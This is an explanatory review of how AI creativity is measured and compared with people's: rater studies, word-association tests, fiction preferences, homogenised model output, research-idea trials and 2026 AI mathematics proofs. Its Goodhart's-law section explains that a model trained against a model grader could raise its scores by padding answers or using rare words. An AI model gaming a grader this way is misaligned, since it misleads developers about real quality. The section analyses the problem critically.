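Four judges whose ratings correlate at 0.5 have a reliability of 0.80. Adding a fifth whose ratings correlate with theirs at only 0.35 lowers the average correlation to 0.44, but the reliability is still 0.80. Replacing one of the four judges with this rater is a stricter test, since it would lower the reliability to 0.75. Addis and colleagues report that replacing a judge with ChatGPT caused no reduction either, but with only about ten works per task, they could easily have missed a drop of that size.

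For a larger study, *Why Large Language Models and Humans Converge and Diverge in Evaluating Creativity*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) collected 1,103 ideas from 293 people. Three trained human raters and six models rated every idea. The models' average rating correlated with the human raters' at 0.50, and the correlations for individual models ranged from 0.41 to 0.52. Most of the models were small or cheap versions, such as GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, so stronger ones might do better.

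Lyu and colleagues also asked the models how important 26 standards were that people use to judge creativity. On average, the models treated 17 as important, and they generally gave little weight to context such as brand and fashion. In a separate experiment with Kickstarter products, such information changed people's creativity ratings but hardly affected the models'. The models may be right to ignore a famous brand name under the standard definition of creativity, but if creativity depends on acceptance by a field, they are leaving out part of what they should measure.

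Bhat, Browne and Bingemann (2025) conclude in *Creativity Benchmark* that models can't replace human judges. They had 678 advertising and marketing professionals compare 11,012 pairs of AI-written ideas for 100 brands. Rankings by three model judges correlated only weakly and inconsistently with the professionals' ranking. But the professionals preferred the top of the 16 models to the bottom one only about 61% of the time. With models this close, even a good judge could easily rank them differently.

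A more serious problem is that some model raters favour answers written by models. Domanti and colleagues tested ChatGPT-4o and two systems trained to rate alternate uses as raters. All three rated ChatGPT-4o's ideas above the students', even against only the more creative half of the students, whom human raters had put ahead of the model.

Much of this preference came from the detail in the answers. The researchers cut each answer down to its core idea, so that an answer explaining how to fill a shoe with sand, pebbles and a toothpick rake would become "portable Zen garden". ChatGPT-4o's average rating of its own ideas then fell from 3.49 to 2.06, while its ratings of both student groups' ideas fell by only about 0.3. All three systems now put the more creative students ahead, though for one the difference was not quite statistically significant. An earlier study that Domanti and colleagues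 cite also shortened answers to their core ideas and still found a preference for machine answers. No people rated the shortened answers, so people may be swayed by detail too.

Models seem useful for a first sort of ideas written by people. They are poorly suited to comparing people's ideas with those of models, because people and models write in different styles and style itself can affect the score.

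### Novel compared with what?

Another way to avoid human raters is to measure how much of a text already exists elsewhere. A simple version splits the text into overlapping five-word sequences and looks each one up in a large collection of writing. A 14-word sentence contains ten such sequences. If three of them appear in the collection, the sentence is 70% novel.

This is a good way to detect copying, but it measures wording rather than ideas. A new argument in plain English may score low, while an old plot in unusual words scores high and gibberish scores 100%.

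In *CreativityPrism*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) combined a measure of this kind with others across eight tasks in divergent thinking, creative writing, and coding and mathematics. They sorted 17 measures into quality, novelty and diversity, and applied them to 17 language models. Novelty is how far an answer departs from what is usual, and diversity is how much a model's answers differ from one another, so a model that gives the same unusual answer every time is novel but not diverse.

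Models that did well on one measure of quality tended to do well on the others, and the same was true of the diversity measures. The novelty measures were barely correlated. One measures how abruptly the meaning shifts between neighbouring sentences in a story, and another measures whether a program solves a coding problem differently from known human solutions. Their correlation was −0.25.

With only 17 models, a correlation has to be beyond about ±0.48 before chance is unlikely to explain it, so this result doesn't show that models that are better at one are worse at the other. It is still a reason to doubt that the two scores measure one underlying ability. Hou and colleagues explain that novelty is always relative to something, and that each task uses a different comparison. They see the weak correlations as a strength, because a varied set of measures covers more of creativity. The data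 also can't rule out that some of the measures are just bad.

*What Shapes a Creative Machine Mind?* (2025) suggests a further reason for the mismatch. In coding or mathematics, where the answer has to be correct, creativity often lies in how the solution is reached, while in a story it lies in the content itself. One scoring method is therefore unlikely to work for both.

CreativityPrism also shows how scoring methods can narrow what a benchmark covers. For most of the measures that rely on a model judge, Hou and colleagues first had people rate a sample of answers, and they dropped measures on which the raters agreed too little. This is sensible quality control, but if Hopkins and colleagues are right that professionals legitimately differ in taste, it also leaves some of what makes creative work good out of the benchmark.

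### Waiting to see what people do with an idea

Patents, citations and adoption rely less on a panel's guess about an idea's future, but each is an imperfect measure. An invention can receive a patent if it is new, useful and not "obvious to a person skilled in the art", even if nobody wants to buy it. According to Boden, an AI program's chip design received one in the early 1980s. Papers attract citations for reasons other than originality. Adoption comes closest to the OECD's definition of innovation, but it also depends on price, marketing and luck.

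These measures also take too long to guide choices between current models. A paper based on an idea from OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model, can't have a five-year citation count before 2029. Slow measures are better suited to checking, years later, whether faster ones predicted anything.

### What happens when a score becomes a target?

Any imperfect measure becomes less reliable when people try to maximise it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. The correlation of 0.50 that Lyu and colleagues found shows the mildest form. Suppose a company generates thousands of ideas and keeps those that models rate two standard deviations above average. If both sets of ratings follow a bell curve, people will on average rate the selected ideas only

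$$0.50 \times 2 = 1$$

standard deviation above average. The selection still helps, but half of the apparent improvement disappears.

Training a model on the score is riskier, because the correlation may not hold for the answers the model learns to produce. If ChatGPT-4o were the grader, a developer could raise the model's scores a lot by teaching it to pad its answers, which is far easier than teaching it to have better ideas. Replacing common words with rare ones could raise scores on the text-overlap measure.

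Measures of originality have an extra weakness, because a rewarded feature stops being original once models are trained to produce it. If raters reward stories with a certain kind of twist, developers will train models to write that twist, and soon every story will have it. A test that takes one answer per prompt can't detect this repetition. Bhat and colleagues therefore collected ten answers to each prompt and measured the average distance between them, but developers could train models to raise that score too.

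Boden predicted in *Creativity and artificial intelligence* (1998) that generating new ideas with AI would be easier than evaluating them automatically. A reliable automatic judge would also solve much of the problem of generating good ideas, since a program could produce a million ideas and keep the best. Current models do not rate ideas reliably enough for this to work.

The usual reply is that a partial measure is still useful if its name matches what it measures. The Divergent Association Task is a reasonable test of how well someone can name unrelated words, but a headline that calls the result "creativity" overstates what was tested. Hou and colleagues publish an overall creativity score for each model, but they advise developers to use only the parts relevant to their own purpose. A publisher worried about copying needs the text-overlap score, while an advertising agency that wants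 many options needs the diversity score.

This reply works well for combination and for much of exploration, where experts share enough standards to compare works. It is much weaker for transformation. Colin quotes Proust's remark that an original painter works like an oculist, whose treatment is unpleasant at first but changes how people see. Experts who rate a transformational work when it first appears have not yet gone through that change, so their agreement that it is bad may be a poor guide to their later judgment.

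## How do models compare with people on creativity tests and creative work?

The largest comparisons of creativity in people and models use the Divergent Association Task, in which participants name ten unrelated words. This avoids relying on expert taste.

Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues (2026), in *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models*, compared 100,000 English-speaking adults with language models on a creativity test, which each model took 500 times. GPT-4 scored above the human average, and Gemini Pro scored about the same as the average. GPT-4 did best at a high temperature, a setting that makes a model's choice of words more random. Its average score there was 85.6, higher than the scores of 72% of people. If human scores follow a bell curve, that is about 0.6 standard deviations above the human average.

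Among a wider set of models released between January 2023 and June 2025, several beat the average person, but none reached the average score of the top half of people. On a bell curve, that score lies 0.8 standard deviations above the overall average, so a model could beat three-quarters of people and still miss it. The comparison also favours people a little, because the researchers picked the top half by their scores on this same test. Some of those people scored well partly by luck and would do worse on a second attempt, whereas the models' average included their unlucky lists. Domanti and colleagues found a similar pattern when they tested unusual uses for objects, with human raters scoring the more creative half of the students above ChatGPT-4o.

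The other large comparison is *Human versus Machine Creativity* (2026), by Dawei Wang and colleagues in *Nature Human Behaviour*. It covers about 10,000 people on four continents and 200,000 answers from models, and both groups averaged about 79, according to HKU Bulletin's *Beating the Bot* (2026). In a summary by one author's institute, Academy of Mathematics and Systems Science's *人类与大语言模型发散性创造力的大规模比较研究* (2025), people scored slightly higher than the nine models on average, and the best people scored far higher. With averages this close, the standardised difference between people and models must be small.

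People's scores varied much more, from around 35 to 95, compared with 70 to 85 for the models. Sample size can't explain this, since the models gave about 20 times as many answers and a larger sample usually has a wider range. But the two ranges measure different things, because the human scores come from thousands of individuals, some of whom probably misread the instructions, while the model scores come from nine systems answering the same question repeatedly.

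Both studies are out of date as guides to the best models. GPT-4, which both tested, was almost three years old when Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues' paper appeared. But newer models wouldn't necessarily do much better. Later versions of GPT-4 did not consistently improve on the original, and *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity*, which tested 35 models of very different sizes, found that extra size helped less and less.

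### Random words beat the models

Because the test rewards only distance, random nouns should do well on it. *Beyond Divergent Creativity* (Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle, 2026) checked this using lists of nouns that a program drew at random from a lexical database. No family of models outscored the random lists at any temperature. Most families did better when the prompt named the test and told them to maximise their score, so familiarity with the test may also help them.

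Nakajima and colleagues then added a requirement that the words fit a cue. Gemini 2.0 Flash's words for "unity", for example, included fragmentation, harmony and coalition. A model's words must be closer to the cue than random words are, and its score is the average distance between the words, as before. On this version, smaller and cheaper models generally beat larger ones.

It would be a mistake to conclude that small models are more creative, because the scoring favours words that only just fit. Suppose the cosine between each word and the cue is $a$, and the words have nothing else in common. The cosine between any two of the words is then $a^2$, which gives a novelty score of

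$$100\,(1 - a^2).$$

Words loosely tied to the cue ($a = 0.3$) score 91, while more closely tied words ($a = 0.5$) score 75. Every model passed the relevance check, so a model could then raise its score with words less closely tied to the cue. The larger models produced words closer to it. Human judges would have to decide whether that makes their answers better or duller. The researchers collected only 99 human lists, from 11 people.

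The choice of measure also matters for longer texts. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues compared film synopses written by models with human ones from a public database. The human synopses ranged more widely in meaning but were more repetitive.

### Fiction by models and by trained writers

Models did poorly in early tests with expert judges. *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026) describes a 2024 study by Chakrabarty and colleagues in which professional writers checked stories against a list of creativity criteria. The models' stories met only a tenth to a third as many criteria as stories by successful authors.

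Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, ran a larger, blind test. They recruited 28 writers, nearly all from leading American master's programmes in creative writing (MFAs), to write excerpts of up to 450 words in the style of 50 acclaimed authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro got the same instructions. For 30 of the authors, the researchers also fine-tuned ChatGPT (trained it further) on each author's complete works. The MFA writers and 516 college-educated general readers then chose between human and AI excerpts. No writer judged their own work.

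The paper reports odds ratios, which can sound more dramatic than the choices behind them. If readers pick the AI excerpt with probability $p$, the odds of picking it are $p/(1-p)$ and the odds of picking the human one are $(1-p)/p$. Dividing one by the other gives

$$\text{OR} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^2.$$

An odds ratio of 8.16 therefore means that readers chose the AI excerpt 74% of the time. The same conversion gives the share of choices that went to the AI in each condition:

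| Readers | Question | Prompted models | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MFA-trained | Better writing | 27% | 58% |
| MFA-trained | Closer to the author's style | 29% | 74% |
| General | Better writing | 57% | 70% |
| General | Closer to the author's style | 51% | 80% |

Fine-tuning reversed the experts' preference, while general readers had preferred the AI's writing from the start. In a companion paper, *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) report somewhat larger figures for the experts, with an 82.7% preference for human writing before fine-tuning and a 62% preference for AI writing after it, perhaps because they combined the votes differently.

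The two groups of readers valued different things. General readers mostly mentioned flow and clarity, while the experts discussed narrative voice, imagery and the characters' inner lives. General readers also barely agreed with one another about quality. On the prompted excerpts, their agreement was 0.08, compared with 0.41 for the experts, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The 57% in the table therefore reflects a slight preference among readers whose tastes varied widely.

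Fine-tuning seems to have worked partly by removing features experts dislike, such as clichés. An AI-writing detector flagged 97% of the excerpts from prompted models but only 3% of those from fine-tuned models.

These results are impressive for models that were about a year old, and they matter to anyone who earns a living by writing in an established style. They are weaker evidence of originality, because the task was to imitate an existing voice (exploration, in Boden's terms) and the fine-tuned model had trained on everything the author had published. The excerpts were also short, and the researchers acknowledge that turning such output into a coherent novel would take further human work.

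### What newer comparisons add

The 2026 studies had mixed results. A Villanova University study tested 1,682 readers using three stories by people and three that an AI had generated from those stories (Beijing News, *国外一项研究显示，AI生成小说的沉浸感更受欢迎*, 2026). Readers struggled to tell them apart and often rated the AI versions higher, at least until they learned who had written them (Mehrotra, *Study finds readers rate AI-written stories higher*, 2026). Because the AI started from finished human stories, the ratings reflect how well it can tell a story more than whether it can invent one.

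Readers still preferred professional literary translations to an AI system's in *AI translation of literary texts is "fine"* (2026), which compared English translations of 15 recent French, Polish and Japanese novels. The AI translations nevertheless scored higher on automatic quality measures. Readers also often chose the version they believed was human, so hiding the labels does not fully remove the effect of who people think the author is.

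The evidence on short drama scripts is more limited. In *Skill Training with Corruption and Reconstruction Loop* (2026), an AI system wrote scripts with and without a library of writing skills it had learned from novels. Five readers, two of whom co-wrote the paper, preferred the scripts written with the library in 49 of 75 judgements. The professional screenwriter among them preferred these scripts to the human originals in 9 of 15 pairs, a split that could easily be due to chance.

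AI judges can badly mislead a developer who wants to know whether a model's fiction is improving. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) compared stories by models that reason before answering with stories by models that don't. A panel of AI judges preferred the reasoning models' stories 89.0% of the time, while human readers did so only 55.2% of the time.

### How a model can win most comparisons and still offer less

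All these tests compare individual pieces of work, so they can miss differences between a model's whole output and the output of many people. In an invented example, suppose people's stories have an average quality score of 75 with a standard deviation of 8, and a model's stories average 79 with a standard deviation of 3. If both follow bell curves, a story by the model would score higher than a randomly chosen person's 68% of the time. But the best of 100 stories by people would score about 95 on average, and the best of 100 by the model only about 87, so a magazine that wants one outstanding story would do better to choose from the people's.

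Quality scores also don't measure repetition across stories. A model could write 100 stories using only five plots, even if readers like each story better than a typical human one.

Models repeat themselves more than people do. About 70% of GPT-4's lists on the word test contained "microscope", and more than 90% of GPT-4 Turbo's contained "ocean". The most common word among people, "car", appeared in 1.4% of people's lists. When Wang's team drew 1,000 words at random from the people's answers and 1,000 from the models', the people's sample had 577 different words and the models' had 181. In fiction, a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues found that plot elements recur across a model's stories, while one person's plot rarely turns up in another's.

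A person who answered the same question 500 times, with no memory of earlier attempts, might also repeat themselves a lot. Comparing a model with a whole population still matters because millions of people take ideas from the same few models.

### Do different models converge on the same answers?

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) argues that different models mostly share the same habits, which limits the benefit of using several. The researchers collected 50 answers per model to each of 100 open-ended requests from real users, and measured how similar the answers were in meaning, with 1 as the maximum. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to a request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, at 0.71 to 0.82 on average.

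Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that such numbers mean little without a suitable comparison. Jiang and colleagues compared them with the similarity between answers to unrelated requests, which is only 0.1 to 0.2. Two answers to the same request share a topic and a format, so they will look alike even if one compares time to a river and the other to a thief. Among pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, 20% to 32% had a similarity above 0.8, compared with about 61% of all same-request pairs in Jiang and colleagues' data. The convergence is therefore real but smaller than it first appeared. The current version of *Artificial Hivemind* accepts part of this objection and describes the unrelated answers as only a reference for the scale.

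Schaeffer and colleagues also dispute the paper's best-known example, in which metaphors for time fall into two groups, rivers and weavers. When they had a model label the original answers, 90.2% compared time to a river and 3.3% to weaving. If anything, this makes the models look less varied. But people have compared time to a river since antiquity, and without human answers to the same request, nobody can tell whether the models' answers are less varied than people's. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online, but suspected that AI had written most of what they received.

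Models also seem to be becoming more similar to each other. In *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) gave the same prompts to 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. They measured the distance between answers from different companies' models, with a lower number meaning more similar answers. On prompts asking for unusual uses of objects, the distance fell from about 0.50 among the earliest models to below 0.40 among the latest. On Jiang and colleagues' 100 requests, it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32.

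The decline appeared in all 1,000 reruns with different selections of models. Its meaning is less certain because the researchers treated each model's whole list of uses as one text, so lists with a similar length and layout could look alike even if the uses differed. The much smaller decline on everyday requests is probably the better guide to what most users would notice.

### A test with a human comparison

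*Human diversity fuels collective creativity* (Dong and Yakura, 2026) provides the human answers missing from the hivemind debate, again for metaphors. The researchers asked 644 people, about half of them native English speakers, to describe experiences such as sitting through a boring class. One group worked alone, a second could use metaphors suggested by GPT-4o, and a third wrote their own metaphors and got AI help only with explaining them.

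The researchers then had three models write as the same people, using each person's age, native language, education and other details. They measured how similar each metaphor was to the average of all the others on the same topic in its group. A high score means the group's ideas were similar.

| Who produced the metaphors | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| People alone | about 0.41 |
| People, with AI help on the explanation | about 0.42 |
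| People, with AI-suggested metaphors | about 0.45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | about 0.56 |
| Qwen3.5-27b | about 0.57 |
| GPT-4o mini | about 0.70 |

Every group of simulated writers was less varied than every group of people. With diversity measured as 1 minus similarity, Claude's output was about three-quarters as diverse as that of people working alone. Among people working alone, non-native speakers wrote more varied metaphors than native speakers, and independent raters judged the two groups' metaphors about equally good.

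This is the most direct evidence that models produce less varied work than people, although it covers one short task and none of the strongest models. Native speakers who used AI suggestions got ratings for novelty and surprise about 5 points higher on a 100-point scale, with the largest gains for the weakest metaphors. The problem could therefore spread, because each of them had a reason to accept suggestions that made the group's ideas more alike.

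### Can prompting and sampling restore variety?

Schaeffer and colleagues argue that users and companies can get more varied answers without retraining a model. They gave 15 models five rewordings of a request for a metaphor. The most effective rewording told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery. With it, the number of different directions the answers spread in rose from 13.8 to 44.8 by one measure.

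Most of that increase may be in wording. When a model sorted the answers by their core idea, the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, a change that chance could explain. The most common idea's share of sortable answers did fall, from 48% to about 34%. But the share of answers that the model couldn't sort roughly doubled, so the count of ideas is uncertain.

Asking a model for several metaphors at once may draw out more variety. In the researchers' sample of 750 answers about time, 132 offered several metaphors instead of one. Excluding those answers lowers the effective number of metaphors from 6.2 to 1.9. Models seem able to produce many alternatives to the river, but they seldom choose them when they give a single answer. The researchers didn't test asking for a list, so we don't know how much it would help.

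The evidence on sampling, the way a model picks each next word, is less encouraging. Jiang and colleagues tried min-p, a method meant to increase variety, but 81% of answer pairs still had a similarity above 0.7. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that min-p had never been shown to increase variety, so its failure is weak evidence about other methods. Raising the temperature made GPT-4 repeat fewer words on the word test. In Wang's study, it also raised scores up to a point, beyond which the output became distorted. Changes to the prompt in the same study helped little or did harm.

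Dong and Yakura combined several of these methods. Having the simulated non-native speakers write in their own languages and then translate lowered Claude's similarity from 0.56 to 0.53. Higher temperatures lowered similarity to about 0.50 for the models they could test, still above the 0.46 of the least varied human group. Only GPT-4o mini at the highest temperature went lower, but about one in seven of its words was then gibberish. Dong and Yakura did not test Schaeffer and colleagues' best prompts, which might narrow the gap further.

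For now, letting people come up with the ideas is the more reliable remedy. Writers who used AI only to explain their own metaphors produced metaphors about as varied as those of writers who worked alone, although their explanations were more alike. Native speakers also got better ratings this way than without AI. Non-native speakers on average did not, so they have little reason to choose this approach over taking the model's suggestions.

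## What would show that a model has innovated?

Readers can judge a metaphor as soon as it is written, but a research idea takes longer to evaluate, and the person who has it may not be the one who makes it work. It therefore helps to divide innovation into four steps: finding a problem worth solving, proposing an idea, carrying it out, and having other people adopt the result. The *Oslo Manual* counts something as an innovation only once it is on the market or in use, but most evidence about AI covers only earlier steps.

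| Evidence | Finding a problem | Proposing an idea | Carrying it out | Adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity tests | Researchers set the task | Tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Expert ratings of research ideas | Researchers set the topic | Tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| TasteVal | Researchers set the problem | Tested | Tested, with a coding agent | Not tested |
| Proofs of famous open problems | People posed the problem | Tested | Tested | Early signs |

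### Research ideas before and after the experiments

Two linked studies from Stanford University show how much can change between proposing an idea and carrying it out. For the first, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Si, Yang and Hashimoto recruited more than 100 researchers in natural language processing, the field that studies how computers handle language. Some wrote new research ideas, and others reviewed these alongside a model's ideas without knowing which were which. The reviewers rated the model's ideas as more novel than the experts' but slightly less feasible.

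The model was part of a system that looked up related papers, generated 4,000 rough ideas per topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament. The reviewers therefore compared the system's top-ranked ideas with ideas that experts had written for the study. This is a fair test of the whole system, but weaker evidence of how good a model's first idea would be.

For the second study, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, randomly assigned ideas from both sources to 43 expert researchers. Each spent over 100 hours on the experiments and wrote a four-page paper, which other experts then reviewed blind. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) lists how the average ratings changed, on a scale from 1 to 10:

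| Rating | Change for the model's ideas | Change for the experts' ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −1.05 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | −1.76 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | −1.88 | −0.05 |
| Overall | −1.98 | −0.63 |

Before anyone tried the ideas, the model's scored higher on effectiveness than the experts' (6.00 to 4.83), but afterwards they scored lower (4.13 to 4.78). The second difference was not statistically significant, so the study shows that the model's lead disappeared, but not that the experts' ideas were better.

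The main reason seems to be that reviewers of the proposals had to guess whether the methods would work, while reviewers of the finished papers could look at the results. Si and colleagues also considered whether the experimenters had changed the ideas too much or replaced the planned evaluation, and found that neither explained the drop. That leaves weaknesses in the ideas, which expert reviewers had failed to spot in the proposals. Novelty ratings fell too, although running an experiment can't make an idea less new, perhaps because a finished paper makes it easier to see how close a method is to earlier work.

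The study covers 43 short projects in one field and uses models from 2024. Nobody seems to have repeated it with current models and published the results. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) instead examines whether models' ideas as a group resemble those in published papers. The closest to an update is TasteVal, on which the best model's experiments used computing time more efficiently than the best expert's. Newer models' ideas therefore probably hold up better in practice, at least on problems that can be scored quickly.

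### What AI proved in 2026

In mathematics, a finished proof is already a result, not just a promising proposal. AI systems solved several of the field's most famous problems in 2026.

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is the conjecture that all the zeros of interest of a certain function lie on a single line. The function determines how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof found with Claude. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, describes the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. By the next day, independent mathematicians had confirmed it with several proof-checkers.

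Two partial results came first. In August, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) described a failed attempt to prove the Riemann hypothesis that still raised the share of zeros known to satisfy it from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%. In October, an OpenAI model proved that no zeros lie in the outer parts of the region where mathematicians had been unable to rule them out. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer explain in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that the number of primes below $x$ therefore differs from the standard estimate by at most roughly $x^{7/8}$. The full hypothesis lowers this bound to roughly $x^{1/2}$. For $x = 10^{16}$, ignoring smaller factors, the possible error falls from $10^{14}$ to $10^{8}$.

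On 26 October, OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory exists in four dimensions. The theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, and physicists had used it for decades without a proof that it is mathematically well defined. Proving that it exists is half of one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. The other half, proving that the theory's lightest particle has a mass above zero, was still open in late November, according to Yam News.

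The most recent of these results, dated 4 December, disproves the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. According to the conjecture, any space with the same overall shape as a four-dimensional sphere can be matched to it smoothly, without creases. OpenAI's model constructed "exotic" spheres that have no smooth match. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that the Lean proof covers one such sphere, while the accompanying papers argue that there are infinitely many.

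### Which objections these results escape

Nobody had solved these problems before, so the models can't have memorised a solution. A program checks the argument itself, so there is no answer key to contain mistakes, as there was in Humanity's Last Exam. Yates (2026) points out in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* that people still have to confirm that the statement in Lean means what mathematicians think it means. This can be quite easy, as in the October result on the zeros, where the statement is nine lines long.

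The comparison with people is also unusually demanding, because mathematicians had worked on the Riemann hypothesis for 167 years, with books, colleagues and no time limit.

But the solution to an unsolved problem can still owe a lot to earlier work. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes a range from reproducing a solution in the literature to recombining known techniques in a way that counts as proper research. A committee of five outside experts accepted the Yang–Mills proof, but wrote in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that OpenAI had not properly credited the human work behind it. One of the two proofs about exotic spheres follows a programme that Morrison co-developed and describes in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!* (2026). The other, a Lean proof, takes a different route.

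A proof can use existing ideas and still be original. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer recognised a favourite trick in OpenAI's solutions to two unrelated problems, and called both solutions "deeply creative". In Boden's terms, this is combination or exploration, like most human mathematics. It is harder to say whether any of the 2026 proofs is transformational. To judge the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, mathematicians would first need a version they can read.

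How much the human contributes also varies. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) summarises Alpöge's own account, in which Alpöge steered the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Both seem to have contributed ideas. Without the full record, outsiders can't tell how far Claude would have got with someone who knew less mathematics.

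### Which selection effects remain

People posed all of these problems, often long ago, and generations of mathematicians had already established that they were worth solving, so the proofs are no evidence that a model can find an important problem by itself.

Mathematicians can check whether a proof is valid, but they may need decades to see the value of a new definition or line of research. The models' record on proofs doesn't show how good they are at inventing new definitions or lines of research.

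Companies could remove one selection effect more easily than the others by reporting their failures. In August, OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a selection of results on problems where the main question had seen no progress for at least a decade. It put the cost of each result at under $2,000. Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI did not say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. Solving ten out of 20 problems would be remarkable, but if OpenAI tried 2,000, the model failed on 99.5% of them, at a total cost of up to $4 million.

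OpenAI did better with its next release, on 6 October, which covered 372 problems. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026) reports that the model had attempted about 4,000. According to Leech and colleagues, the papers fully solve 63% of the 372 and settle special cases of another 27%. The rate of full solutions is therefore

$$\frac{0.63 \times 372}{4000} \approx 0.06.$$

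A 6% success rate on open research problems, with about three hours of ordinary computing for each, would have seemed implausibly high two years earlier, but the model still did not succeed on the other 94%. OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the results, so it is unclear how much people contributed to the rest.

### Fixing the list of problems in advance

Epoch AI built FrontierMath: Open Problems so that nobody could choose the problems after seeing which ones a model had solved. *FrontierMath*, Epoch AI's January 2026 announcement of a 14-problem pilot, calls the benchmark "essentially a preregistration of the interestingness of a set of math problems". Preregistration means publishing a study's plan before collecting the data.

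Working mathematicians propose problems that they or others have tried and failed to solve. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, an editorial board places each problem in one of four tiers, from "moderately interesting" to "breakthrough". A top-tier solution would be a candidate for one of the year's best results in all of mathematics. Because the tier is public before the problem is solved, a sceptic can't call the problem trivial only after an AI solves it, and a company can't present a minor one as a landmark.

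Every problem also needs a program that can check a proposed solution. One problem is to find a polynomial of degree 23 with a particular kind of symmetry. This seems to require a new idea, but a computer can quickly check a candidate.

The January announcement also lists in advance what would make a solution less impressive:

- A person did the conceptual part of the work.
- An overlooked paper already contained most of the solution.
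- The model suggested a search, and a supercomputer did the rest.
- The checking program accepted something weaker than the mathematicians had intended.

The first solution came from GPT-5.4 Pro, after two people outside Epoch prompted it with a problem from the lowest tier. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that three other models could also solve it at least some of the time. Epoch removes a problem once someone solves it, since later models could look up the answer. Removing solved problems can hide progress in tests of office work, but Epoch records each solution and doesn't report a percentage. A percentage would be hard to interpret because Epoch guesses that between 10% and 40% of the problems have no solution that its programs could accept.

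#### What a checking program leaves out

Such a program can usually confirm that an object exists, but not that no such object exists. Editorial board member Dan Romik observed that a disproof of the Riemann hypothesis would suit the benchmark, but a proof would not. Romik expected AI breakthroughs to be fairly short for at least another year, and to consist mostly of counterexamples and rare objects.

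That forecast was out of date within months. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is neither short nor a counterexample, and only 78 of the 372 results in OpenAI's October release are counterexamples. The worry that AI might be good only at problems that suit the benchmark now looks much weaker. However, the July list included a problem that amounts to disproving the smooth Poincaré conjecture in four dimensions, and OpenAI's model disproved that conjecture in December.

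A second benchmark, FrontierMath Erdős, asks for proofs in Lean instead, so it can include general statements. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing the mathematician Paul Erdős's questions, chose 68 that were open and important in August 2026. Each model got one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300. GPT-6 Astra solved two, or 3%, and four other models solved none, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026).

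Epoch then let Astra try again with larger budgets, which brought the total number of problems solved to five. The successful attempts cost between $47 and $1,384 each, but with the failures included, Epoch spent over $220,000, or about $44,000 per problem solved. A press release that listed only the successes would have been accurate, but it would have made the results look at least 30 times cheaper.

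These scores reflect the budget and the extra work of writing in Lean as well as mathematical ability. One 18-page proof by an OpenAI model took 1.2 million lines to formalise. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 problems had solutions by 29 October, many of them from OpenAI's release. A quarter of these hard problems had been solved in about two months, so the 3% score was a poor guide to what AI companies could already do with unreleased models.

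### Is solving famous problems the right goal?

On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but argued that companies harm mathematics by using famous problems as a benchmark, because a solution is only a proxy for the understanding mathematicians want. Harris (2026) had made a similar point in June in *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI*, writing that the discipline's main goal is to expand human understanding.

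As with licensing exams, success tells us less about a model than about a person. A person who solves a famous problem nearly always understands the solution, can explain it to others, and has often built new theory along the way, so the solution is good evidence of these other achievements. A model can solve the problem without them. The Riemann hypothesis is an extreme case. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version of the proof passed 250,000 pages, and that Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

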